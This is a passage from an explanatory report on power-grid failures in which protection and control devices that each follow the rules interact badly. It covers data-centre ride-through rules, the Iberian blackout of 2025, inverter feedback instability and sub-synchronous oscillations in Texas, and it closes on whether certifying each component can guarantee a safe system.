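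In POWER Magazine, Savalia argues that "no individual setting was wrong". Each data centre had good reason to be cautious, because switching to battery costs almost nothing and interrupting the computers can cost a great deal. In Savalia's view, the failure was that nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the utility's reclosing and the data centres' dip counting. The thousands of near-identical data centre devices also lacked the set order of operation that line relays have.

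The 2024 evidence supports Savalia. Most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, so the sites that disconnected then had already stayed connected through two dips just as deep. Making them more tolerant of any single dip would have changed little. Sensitivity may have mattered more in 2026 if high voltage triggered the second wave, but neither PJM nor Dominion has published the sites' settings alongside the voltages they measured.

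Savalia's claim that every setting was acceptable is also less certain for 2026. NERC's standards did not apply to data centres, but Dominion had its own rule. Egan and Choi (2026) report in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* that the rule requires large electronic loads to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. Any site covered by this rule that disconnected because of the dips would have broken it. The July findings do not include the number of sites covered, so the 2026 event, unlike the 2024 event, cannot count as a clear case of interaction failure.

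If the sites are too sensitive, each owner can widen its own limits, but if the problem is coordination, data centres and utilities each need information that the other holds. Savalia wants data centres to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours, and wants utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that site engineers can allow for them.

### National rules

NERC issued its highest level of alert on large computing loads on 4 May 2026, with replies due by 3 August. It asked planners to collect the settings of data centres' power supplies and the voltages at which the sites reconnect. The alert recommends action but is not an enforceable standard.

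On 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for these loads by 31 December. The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The standards need FERC's approval to take effect.

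As Wharton described the drafts in August, this first set would make utilities write connection requirements for large computing sites and make planners collect data for modelling them, including when the sites trip and how they recover. It would not set any minimum for voltage or frequency ride-through, so it would help planners predict a mass disconnection but would not forbid one. Henry says in *Large Load Risk* that a NERC working group is preparing a request for a separate ride-through standard, and PJM expects it in 2027.

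They would also leave out smaller sites. NERC's April draft would have registered loads of 20 MW or more, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, but by August the proposed threshold was 50 MW. A higher threshold spares small operators the cost of compliance, but the British event suggests a drawback, since many small units with the same settings can matter as much as one large one.

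### PJM's ride-through proposal

PJM is moving faster. On 18 June, FERC ordered PJM to show whether its rules dealt adequately with large loads, and on 16 November PJM proposed ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply to connect. Existing sites would have a year from the proposed start date of 16 January 2027 or from the start of their commercial operation, whichever is later. This proposal also needs FERC's approval.

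PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), written in September before the final filing, gives these minimum times:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | Indefinite |
| 0.80 to just below 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
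| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

Under such a rule, a site agrees to stay connected as long as a disturbance remains within stated limits. The 2024 dips would have been well within those limits, since the longest lasted only 0.066 seconds.

A site could meet every requirement in this table and still disconnect after three dips, so the draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site based only on the number of dips. If equipment limits make a counter necessary, the site must ride through at least six dips in 90 seconds. That covers the 2024 sequence of six dips in 82 seconds, but not a seventh dip from another attempt to re-energise a line. Egan and Choi report that American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, requires large loads to ride through at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A data centre with the typical counter could meet that rule and still disconnect at the third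 dip.

The draft also applies the lesson of the Blue Cut fire by prohibiting frequency protection from acting on an instantaneous measurement alone. The protection must filter its readings or wait long enough to avoid a false trip.

PJM Inside Lines says these requirements would have reduced the impact of the July 2026 event if sites had followed them. That seems likely, but the announcement gives no simulation or estimate of how much load would have stayed connected. Covering existing sites is important because their equipment caused the events so far. Texas approved a ride-through rule in July 2026, but it exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some others that had signed agreements by then.

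Even if every site complies with the rule, a disturbance slightly beyond its limits could disconnect many of them together if their owners set equipment to disconnect as soon as the rule allows. Under-frequency load shedding avoids this by disconnecting customers in steps, but PJM's draft does not require sites to spread out their disconnection points. The same problem can arise when sites reconnect. NERC warned after the 2024 event that large blocks of load could upset the grid by reconnecting in an uncontrolled way, and PJM plans in early 2027 to develop limits on how fast sites may ramp up.

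## How did voltage controls and protection settings combine in the Iberian blackout of 2025?

In Virginia in July 2026, data centres that disconnected from the grid apparently raised the voltage enough to disconnect others. Generators had disconnected in a similar way in Spain on 28 April 2025, and that time the grid collapsed. Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 pm, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some for up to 16 hours.

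ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind in Europe and attributes it to "a combination of many interacting factors". These included devices that followed the rules as well as devices that apparently did not.

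### The half hour before

Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid went through two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth between regions. The first, at 0.63 hertz, came from a converter in southern Spain. The second, at about 0.2 hertz, was a well-known swing between Iberia and eastern Europe.

Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations by following a joint protocol. They reduced Spain's exports to France and reconnected transmission lines, including ten at 400 kV according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). The oscillations died down, but less power was now spread over more lines, so each line carried less. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raised the voltage.

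Because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and hold voltage down. They reconnected some afterwards. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest by hand.

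None of this broke an operating limit. At 12:32 the voltage on the 400-kV network was below 420 kV, and the oscillations had stopped.

### From rising voltage to collapse

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the final report:

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 |
| Same period | Small wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect | 208 |
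| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips | |

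The first row matters because of how the renewable plants handled reactive power. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the real power they generated, whatever the voltage was doing. If a plant's output changes by ΔP, the reactive power it absorbs changes by:

ΔQ = tan(arccos(pf)) × ΔP

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) for each megawatt it generates. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption in 48 seconds. These plants absorbed less reactive power as the voltage rose, when plants under voltage control would have absorbed more.

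Net demand on local networks also grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected when their voltage got too high. The transmission grid had to supply the difference. This further reduced the power flowing through some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

The Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage protection. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so their loss pushed the voltage up elsewhere. The next group of plants tripped 19 seconds later, with the voltage at 435.4 kV at one of the Badajoz trips, according to Modern Power Systems. The third group followed within about a second. In Spain the voltage stayed above 1.1 per unit, or 440 kV on this network, for a total of 16 seconds. The section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that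 this was not a violation on the European incident scale, which counts high voltage only after 30 seconds.

After so many generators disconnected, frequency fell and the remaining Iberian generators fell out of step with those in France. Relays on the connecting lines detected this and separated the two grids. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia from heavy rotating machinery, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Iberia in step. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

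WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some units tripped because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also warned that poorly synchronised clocks made the exact order of events uncertain, and that its list might omit some trips.

### How safeguards used up each other's margin

A plant's overvoltage margin is the gap between the present voltage and the level at which its relay disconnects it. When another plant trips and stops absorbing an amount of reactive power Q, the voltage at this relay rises by roughly S × Q, where S expresses how closely the two sites are linked electrically. In simplified form, the relay starts to act if:

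S × Q ≥ V(trip) − V(now)

Suppose a trip raises the voltage nearby by 8 kV. A neighbouring plant that disconnects at 440 kV will stay connected if the voltage there was 420 kV before the trip, but not if it was 433 kV. Any measure that raises voltage across a region can therefore cause a trip to spread when it would otherwise have stayed local, even if no relay or plant has changed.

The measures used to damp the oscillations also reduced the voltage margin. Operators could see only part of this reduction, because control rooms monitor transmission voltage and not the voltage at each plant's relay. Overvoltage relays then disconnected plants to protect their equipment, which reduced the margin at neighbouring plants.

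Spain's rules already left little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the network and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The harmonised European range for 400-kV networks is 380 to 420 kV, and Portugal kept to the 420 kV limit. Spain allowed its network to reach 435 kV on occasion, which Digital Substation traces to a 1998 operating procedure. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The guaranteed margin at the top of the permitted range was therefore zero or 5 kV, compared with 15 or 20 kV under a 420 kV limit.

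This narrow gap cannot by itself explain the Granada trip, which happened when the 400-kV network was at only 417.9 kV. The relay may have measured voltage on the far side of a transformer, which has adjustable taps that change the ratio between its two sides. If earlier adjustments had left the lower-voltage side 5% high, a relay there would have measured the equivalent of 439 kV, ignoring the voltage drop inside the transformer. The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement from Granada. Automatic tap changers typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so they could not have corrected this during a fast rise. Alternatively, the relay's threshold may have been set too low. The panel found both kinds of problem among Spanish plants.

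Operators also had little time to respond. Some relays tripped with no delay, while reconnecting a shunt reactor required a person to decide and act. Alalem Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only fast automatic control by generators, direct-current links and similar electronic equipment could have limited the voltage. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing such control that day, few of them in the south, where the cascade began. In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) have since proposed a method for calculating how much fast reserve a grid needs to respond before its relays trip.

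### Did load shedding make matters worse?

Automatic load shedding began at about 12:33:19 in response to falling frequency. Disconnecting customers can also raise voltage, partly because they stop absorbing reactive power.

The Spanish government said in June 2025 that load shedding may have contributed to the rise in voltage, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Bialek is more definite and lists load shedding as a cause of further voltage increases and further trips. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US research institute EPRI, makes the general point that load-shedding schemes sometimes worsen overvoltage.

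The panel was more cautious. It found that the Spanish and Portuguese defence plans met the applicable requirements, and its presentation describes them as "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature", which does not amount to blaming them. The presentation's diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by "load & generators" but does not single out load shedding; pumps, for example, also disconnected automatically. Alalem Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that overvoltage was already widespread before load shedding started.

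Load shedding may have hastened the collapse but did not start the cascade, because all three groups of generators had already disconnected and Iberia was already falling out of step. A separate weakness is that shedding a district with many solar panels also disconnects their generation. The panel recommended shedding schemes that account for this, and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency.

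### Which parts followed the rules?

Much of the equipment that contributed to the blackout operated as the rules required or allowed. Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor because Spanish regulations required it. Solar and renewable energy associations point out in pv Europe that their members were not legally allowed to help control voltage. Spain changed this on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. The operators who damped the oscillations followed their protocol, and load shedding worked as designed.

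Other parts apparently broke the rules. The panel found that overvoltage protection at some plants was set to disconnect them at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected. By the definitions used for the earlier cases, such a setting is a defect. Conventional power stations were supposed to match their reactive power to a reference value in at least 75% of samples, and several fell short that morning. The panel did not conclude that they had broken the rules, since some may have had exemptions.

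A third set of causes lay in rules that did not fit together:

- Grid operators could let the voltage rise to 435 kV, while some plants could lawfully disconnect at the same level.
- Fixed-power-factor plants had no limit on how fast they could change output, so a change in their schedule could move the voltage about as abruptly as switching a piece of equipment.
- Conventional plants had a target for reactive power, but the rules did not say how quickly they had to respond and imposed no penalty for missing it.
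- Defence plans watched mainly for low frequency, although the grid could also fail through high voltage.

Inspecting plants one by one could have revealed the low disconnection thresholds. But a plant that disconnected at 435 kV and ran at a fixed power factor would still have passed, even though a region full of such plants would have been prone to this kind of cascade. In that respect, the blackout supports the idea that parts that each comply with the rules can be dangerous together.

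The evidence does not show that Iberia would have blacked out that day if every part had complied with the rules. Showing that would require rerunning the event with every relay set according to the rules, as the San Diego inquiry reran its event with individual schemes changed. Neither the panel's presentation nor Power Magazine's account reports such a run. The panel also groups two kinds of fault together when it says that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". Settings that diverged from requirements were defects, but those that were only misaligned with system needs may have been legal, and the presentation does not give the number of each. The voltage was already climbing before the first large trip, partly because of lawful reductions in output, but the Granada trip at 417.9 kV may well have broken the rules. The Iberian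 blackout is therefore much weaker evidence of interaction failure than San Diego's, even though it was far larger.

### The dispute over responsibility

The expert panel did not assign responsibility or interpret the rules, as the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, told the lower house of parliament. The CNMC and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, both had members on the panel, but experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

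In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica blames the power plants, saying that the generators that set off the cascade disconnected incorrectly and that conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they were required to absorb. It had planned the day assuming that all of them would comply. When the panel reported, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that the findings confirmed its own analysis and that it had followed the rules before, during and after the blackout.

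EPRI's review puts more emphasis on how the system was run. It describes a systemic problem with voltage control, more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, and fewer scheduled voltage-controlling units than on any other day of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large generating companies with an interest in the review's conclusions, paid for it.

On 17 April 2026 the regulator opened a case against Red Eléctrica and others against power plants. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports 19 cases against plants, including some owned by Iberdrola and Endesa. According to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*, the regulator has said that the alleged breaches do not in themselves establish what caused the blackout. The proceedings can take nine to 18 months. In May, Red Eléctrica (2026) denied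 any infringement and accused the regulator of a conflict of interest.

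## When do controllers that are stable alone become unstable together?

After the 2025 blackout, Spain began to let renewable plants help control voltage. These plants use feedback controllers, which measure the voltage and keep adjusting the plant's reactive power to correct it. Relays do harm by disconnecting equipment, but feedback controllers can cause trouble while everything stays connected. If several controllers correct the same voltage at once, their combined correction can be too large. The voltage then overshoots its target, the controllers all correct in the other direction, and the swings can grow.

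### Four inverters at one point

Suppose n identical inverters connect to the grid at the same place. At time step t the voltage there differs from its target by an error e(t), in per unit. Each inverter measures the error and one step later supplies reactive power of −k·e(t), where k is the strength of its response. The grid's reactance X determines how far the voltage moves for each unit of reactive power. A steady disturbance, such as strong solar output nearby, would raise the voltage by d if no inverter responded. Together these give:

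e(t+1) = d − nkX·e(t)

The product nkX is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. If the voltage settles, it does so where e(t+1) equals e(t), at an error of e* = d/(1 + nkX). Subtracting e* from both sides of the first equation gives:

e(t+1) − e* = −nkX·(e(t) − e*)

At each step, the deviation from e* changes sign and its size is multiplied by nkX, so the voltage settles only if nkX is below 1.

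Take kX = 0.3 and d = 0.02, so the voltage would be 2% high without any control:

| Inverters | Loop gain | Error over the first five steps | Would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.020, 0.014, 0.016, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.020, 0.002, 0.018, 0.004, 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.020, −0.004, 0.025, −0.010, 0.032 | 0.009, but never does |

One inverter alone settles almost immediately. Three together settle slowly, because each step removes only a tenth of the remaining deviation. With four inverters, the oscillation grows.

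Each of the four inverters would pass a test alone on this grid. The fourth is no different from the other three, and removing any one of the four would make the voltage settle again. If the oscillation caused damage, it would meet all three conditions for an interaction failure.

### Weaker responses or smaller steps

One remedy is to weaken each inverter's response. At kX = 0.2, four inverters have a loop gain of 0.8 and the voltage settles, but the remaining error is 0.011, compared with the 0.009 that the stronger response would leave if it settled.

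Smaller steps avoid this cost. Each inverter moves only a fraction a of the way from its present output to the output its rule calls for. The equation becomes:

e(t+1) = a·d + [1 − a(1 + nkX)]·e(t)

The final error is still d/(1 + nkX), but the voltage now settles whenever the term in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means:

0 < a < 2/(1 + nkX)

For four inverters, the upper limit on a is 2/2.2, or 0.91. With a = 0.5, the successive errors are 0.020, 0.008, 0.0092 and 0.0091, so the voltage settles within a few steps.

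The limit still depends on n. A fraction of 0.5 works for up to nine of these inverters but not for ten. A fraction of 0.1 works for up to 63, but a lone inverter would then need about 17 steps to remove 90% of its deviation, compared with two steps at full response. Whoever chooses a must therefore either know roughly how many other inverters will connect or accept slow control.

### Inverters spread along a feeder

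A real feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to customers, has inverters at different places that affect each other to different degrees. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (Zhou, Farivar and colleagues, 2018) extends a 2013 conference paper by Farivar, Chen and Low to cover this case. It replaces the single reactance with a matrix **X**, whose entry X_ij is the rise in voltage at location i for each unit of reactive power at location j. On a feeder that branches like a tree, X_ij is the reactance of the lines shared by the routes from the substation to i and to j. No entry is negative, so inverters that respond to the same high voltage all push the voltage in the same direction.

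A second matrix, **A**, lists the steepest slope of each inverter's response. The voltages settle if:

σ_max(**AX**) < 1

The largest singular value, σ_max, is the most that the matrix can magnify any pattern of deviations. If all n inverters are at the same location and have the same slope k, the condition reduces to nkX < 1.

Zhou and colleagues also give a cruder test that is easier to apply. The voltages settle if the largest row total of **X**, multiplied by the steepest slope of any inverter, is below 1. Each row total adds up the influence of every inverter on one location, so it tends to rise as inverters join and as the feeder gets longer.

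For partial steps the limit has the same form as before, with the largest eigenvalue of **AX** in place of nkX:

0 < a < 2/(1 + λ_max(**AX**))

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a feeder that fails one of them may still settle. They also assume a simplified model that ignores line losses, and they require a known maximum slope for every controller, which may be hard to establish for a trained controller.

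There is always exactly one set of voltages that satisfies every inverter's rule. In an unstable system, the inverters can't reach it. Steeper responses bring these voltages closer to the target but make them harder to reach, as in the four-inverter example.

Frequency control has a similar structure. *Damping Ratio and Convergence Rate Analysis for Inverter-Based Power Systems* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a network of inverters into separate loops, each with a gain that depends on how the inverters are connected. The loop with the largest gain has the weakest damping, meaning its oscillations die away most slowly relative to their frequency. The loop with the smallest gain takes longest to settle. As with voltage, these network-dependent gains do not appear on any one inverter's data sheet.

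### Limits and delays

Real inverters can supply only a limited amount of reactive power. If the four inverters together can move the voltage by at most 0.03, the oscillation stops growing, but the error keeps alternating between 0.032 and −0.010. Half the time, it is larger than the 0.02 error the inverters were meant to correct.

Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation. They modelled a 12-kV feeder with 16 connection points and inverters that could each supply or absorb up to 100 kilovolt-amperes of reactive power. Under a standard rule that reached this limit at a 5% voltage error, the feeder oscillated between two operating points. Partial steps with a = 0.3 made it settle. The oscillation persisted when they added two lines to turn the tree into a mesh. Zhu and Liu also proved that a system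 that meets their stability condition stays stable when inverters reach their limits. In an unstable design, the limits stop the oscillation from growing but do not end it.

The oscillation in this model depends on the delay. Without it, the inverters would bring the error straight to d/(1 + nkX) at any loop gain. When they respond late, each one corrects an error that the others have already started to correct. If measurements arrive another step later, the upper limit on *a* falls from 2/(1 + nkX) to 1/(nkX), so a fraction of 0.5 works for at most six inverters instead of nine. Delay also matters in practice. Fan's *Replication and Identification of Causes of Grid Oscillations* lists slow plant-level voltage control among the causes of oscillations on weak grids.

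### When the grid changes and the controllers do not

Loop gain depends on the grid as well as on the inverters. When a line goes out of service, power takes a longer or more heavily loaded route, and X rises. Engineers measure a connection's strength by its short-circuit ratio, the power the grid could feed into a fault at that point divided by the plant's capacity. X, measured relative to the plant's capacity, is roughly one divided by this ratio.

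ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, describes a 2011 case in which the short-circuit ratio at a wind plant fell to 2 with one line out of service. At high wind speeds, the voltage developed oscillations of about 4 hertz that did not die away. In the simple model, a ratio of 2 means an X of about 0.5, so each adjustment by the plant changed its own voltage substantially.

Heavier demand can have a similar effect. *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks* (2013) tested local controllers on a standard model feeder with 34 connection points. The same control method returned voltages to their targets after random changes of 10%, but failed to do so when demand tripled.

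Clusters of plants and weak grid connections often occur together because wind and solar developers build where land and weather are good, which is often far from large power stations. *Analysis, modelling and mitigation of sub-synchronous oscillations in a weak grid* (2026) investigates repeated oscillations in a remote part of Australia with a long, sparse network and many inverter-based plants close together. The oscillations came and went, which fits a system close to its stability limit, although other explanations are possible.

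### Texas, 22 October 2009

The best-documented early case involved a different kind of feedback. Long transmission lines often have series capacitors, which cancel part of the line's reactance so that it can carry more power. At 50% compensation, they cancel half of it. But a capacitor and an inductance in series also form a resonant circuit, in which current naturally swings at the frequency:

f = 60 × √(X_C/X_L)

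X_C is the capacitor's reactance at 60 hertz, and X_L is the circuit's. With 50% compensation, the line alone would resonate at about 42 hertz. Transformers and generators add inductance, which lowers the resonant frequency. Resistance normally makes oscillations at this frequency die away within a fraction of a second.

An overhead ground wire fell on a 345-kV line in south Texas, and relays correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. According to NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011), this left two wind farms connected to the grid through a single 80-mile line with 50% series compensation. The farms had about 300 turbines and a capacity of 485 MW. In each turbine, an electronic converter controlled the current in the generator's rotor.

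*SSCI Studies using EMTP* (Bainy, 2022) reports that current began to oscillate at 20 to 30 hertz within 150 milliseconds. At these frequencies the turbines acted as a negative resistance, adding more energy to each swing than the line's resistance removed, so the swings grew. Within 200 milliseconds the voltage passed 1.5 per unit and damaged turbines. It had reached nearly 2 per unit by the time the series capacitors were out of the circuit, about 1.5 seconds after the fault.

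Ordinary protection did not reliably detect the oscillation. Gross (2010), in *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions*, played the recorded currents back through a relay with sensitive overcurrent settings. Two of its elements detected the event and then reset, and a third did not respond. Manufacturers said that no relay on the market could detect the condition. Engineers had a new method ready by January 2010, which Gross describes, and in a replay of the event it gave a trip signal 170 milliseconds after the oscillation began. That is an improvement on 1.5 seconds, but Gross had estimated that a scheme would need to decide within about 100 milliseconds to prevent damage.

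The event fits the definition of an interaction failure fairly well. The line relays worked properly, and neither account reports a turbine or capacitor that broke its specification. However, the turbines had no specification for this kind of oscillation, because wind developers at the time did not usually study it. Removing the capacitors from the circuit ended the oscillation, so doing it sooner would have prevented at least some of the damage.

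It is less clear how much the controls contributed. Gross attributes the event to the turbines' control system. NERC reports that later studies found that the generators themselves resonated with the capacitors and that the controls made the resonance worse. Induction generators can act as a negative resistance even without electronic control.

Chatterjee, Nekkalapu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow*, simulated a similar network and produced an oscillation by raising control gains in the wind farm from 2 to 4. This shows that control settings can determine whether a network oscillates. But they had chosen a capacitor that left the system barely stable, and in 2009 the trigger was the loss of a line, with no change in gains.

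### Plants studied one at a time

After 2009, ERCOT required new generation projects to study the risk of these oscillations. In 2017 the oscillations happened again, three times, on a different 345-kV line in Texas. The wind plants involved had all completed studies, identified the risk and installed controls to prevent it, and *South Texas SSR* (Huang and Gong, 2018) confirms that the controls were in service.

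O'Keefe, Rezaei and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of 2017 Wind Farms into Series Capacitor Sub-Synchronous Oscillation Events*, then tried to reproduce the events using the turbine manufacturers' own models:

| Date | Frequency (hertz) | What happened | What the simulation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 25.6 | Two plants tripped within a second | The same |
| 27 September | 22.5 | Two plants tripped within 0.4 seconds | Oscillation suppressed, no trips |
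| 27 October | 26.5 | Oscillation died away, no trips | Two plants trip |

On 24 August, the capacitors' own protection had already bypassed them once, which stopped the oscillation. About 20 minutes later, with the line still out of service, staff put the capacitors back in service and the oscillation returned immediately. The instruments operators usually rely on take 30 to 60 readings a second, too few to show an oscillation at these frequencies. Such an event can look like an ordinary relay trip to control room staff. None of the three events caused damage.

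The original studies had examined each plant without its neighbours. If interactions with those neighbours caused the instability, these events would be a real-world version of the four-inverter example. But O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear whether this omission caused the failure. The models were also wrong in both directions, and their results changed markedly with each plant's initial output, so inaccurate models of individual plants could be to blame. One manufacturer fixed its turbines by updating their controllers, which suggests the original design was at least part of the problem. Huang and Gong nevertheless concluded that studies near series capacitors must include detailed models of nearby units, even those with preventive controls.

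### Tracing who takes part

Once an oscillation has started, engineers need to know which controllers are sustaining it. One method, called dissipating energy flow, uses voltage and current measurements to calculate whether a device is, on average, adding energy to the oscillation or absorbing it.

In *Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* (2023), Dong, Wang and colleagues used this method and a second one to locate the sources of a real oscillation in Hawaii. An oil-fired power plant had tripped, and the whole island's grid began to oscillate at 18 to 20 hertz. They believed theirs was the first report of inverters driving such an oscillation across an entire transmission system.

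Whether a device feeds an oscillation or absorbs energy from it can depend on the frequency. In one simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, a wind farm and a conventional generator both fed an oscillation at 25 hertz. After a change to the wind farm's control settings, a second oscillation appeared at 105 hertz. The wind farm fed this one too, but the conventional generator absorbed energy from it. Disconnecting the generator might therefore have helped with the first oscillation but worsened the second.

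The other main approach is to model the whole system with approximate linear equations and calculate its modes, the patterns in which it can oscillate. A participation factor then measures how strongly each part of each controller is involved in a given mode. *An Integrated EMT Small-Signal Stability Analysis Tool for Power Systems* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this analysis for models detailed enough to capture fast inverter controls. So far, the researchers have demonstrated it only on a standard test system with four conventional generators and no inverters. The mode frequencies it calculated differed from those of an established program by up to 11%. Its results also included a few false unstable modes, caused by the way it modelled customer demand, which the researchers removed by hand. This is a serious limitation in a tool for finding unstable modes,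 although they plan to correct the demand model.

Changing a setting can also shift participation. Kook and Park (2026), in *An Interaction Sensitivity Framework in Perturbation Space*, developed a way to calculate these shifts and tested it on a simulated grid with wind turbines. The least-damped mode mainly involved the phase-locked loop, the part of an inverter's control that tracks the timing of the grid's voltage. Raising one of the loop's gains from 5 to 50 made the system more stable, so lowering a gain is not always safer.

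Even a perfect trace may not identify one device to fix. In the four-inverter example, each inverter has a participation factor of exactly one quarter. Disconnecting any one of them would stop the oscillation, and so would weakening all four responses by a fifth. The choice therefore has to depend on other factors, such as cost or which inverter was connected last.

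## Can certifying each component guarantee a safe system?

Certifying each component does not in general guarantee a safe system, since the four inverters that destabilised one another would each have passed a test alone. Certification can still guarantee particular properties, such as that oscillations will die away, if the rule in the test comes from a proof that any system built from parts meeting stated conditions has that property. Such a proof is called a compositional guarantee, and its value depends on how well a real grid meets those conditions.

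### Why separate approvals may not add up

A device is tested under a fixed set of grid conditions, but other devices later change those conditions. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had this problem in the West Murray Zone, a weak part of the grid in Victoria and New South Wales. *Connecting generators in the West Murray Zone* explains that AEMO had traditionally assessed new generators one by one. Then many neighbouring wind and solar farms came up for approval at once, and their control settings changed repeatedly during approval, construction and testing. A study of one plant could therefore rely on outdated settings for the plants around it.

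In September 2019, AEMO limited five generators in the zone by 50% to control oscillations that followed faults. It also decided to study projects one at a time, adding each plant to a shared model with its final settings before assessing the next. Otherwise, later plants could invalidate solutions it had already approved for earlier ones.

Fixing each component's problems separately can cause similar trouble. In 2020, Australian rules required each new generator to offset its own harm to the grid. An owner could do this by installing a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine that supports the voltage. *System strength investigation* (2020), by AEMC, the commission that writes the electricity market's rules, reports concerns that many separate condensers would make the grid harder to operate and could create new security risks.

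Components approved separately can also rely on the same spare margin. Suppose a grid can withstand the sudden loss of 1,000 MW, and its rules let any plant of up to 400 MW disconnect during a severe voltage dip. Each plant passes because the grid can withstand losing it alone. If three 400 MW plants disconnect in the same dip, the grid loses 1,200 MW, which is more than it can withstand.

The safe setting for a device can also depend on its neighbours. In *Next-Generation Grid Codes*, Häberle, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that devices that meet today's rules can still make a grid unstable. They derive a limit on how far a plant may let its voltage move in response to reactive power. For a simple controller, this limit is inversely proportional to the total strength of the lines linking the plant to its neighbours. If new lines double that total, the limit halves, even though the plant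 itself hasn't changed.

A component's approval can therefore become outdated as the system around it changes. The S Line scheme in California still met its specification in 2011, years after changes to the grid had made its purpose doubtful. New standards do not always solve this problem. The European standard on electrical resonance between trains and their power supply, published in Estonia by EVS (2025), does not apply to equipment already in service.

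### Leveson and Perrow

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues generally against relying on component tests. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her view that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Accidents often result from unintended interactions, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that this can happen when no part has failed. DNV, itself a certification company, takes the same position in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*.

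Component tests can sometimes be enough, even when safety depends on a property of the whole system. The weight of a lorry's load, for example, is a property of the whole load. If the lorry can carry 10 tonnes and has room for 20 crates, a limit of 500 kg per crate guarantees a safe total, and a worker can check the crates one at a time. But consistent with Leveson's principle, that limit has to be worked out from the lorry's capacity and the number of crates, and can't be found by studying a crate alone.

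Managing safety only at the system level also faces a practical objection. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (Huang, Häberle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a complete model of a grid with many inverters is too large to analyse. Nobody has such a model anyway, because grid operators and manufacturers keep their data separate.

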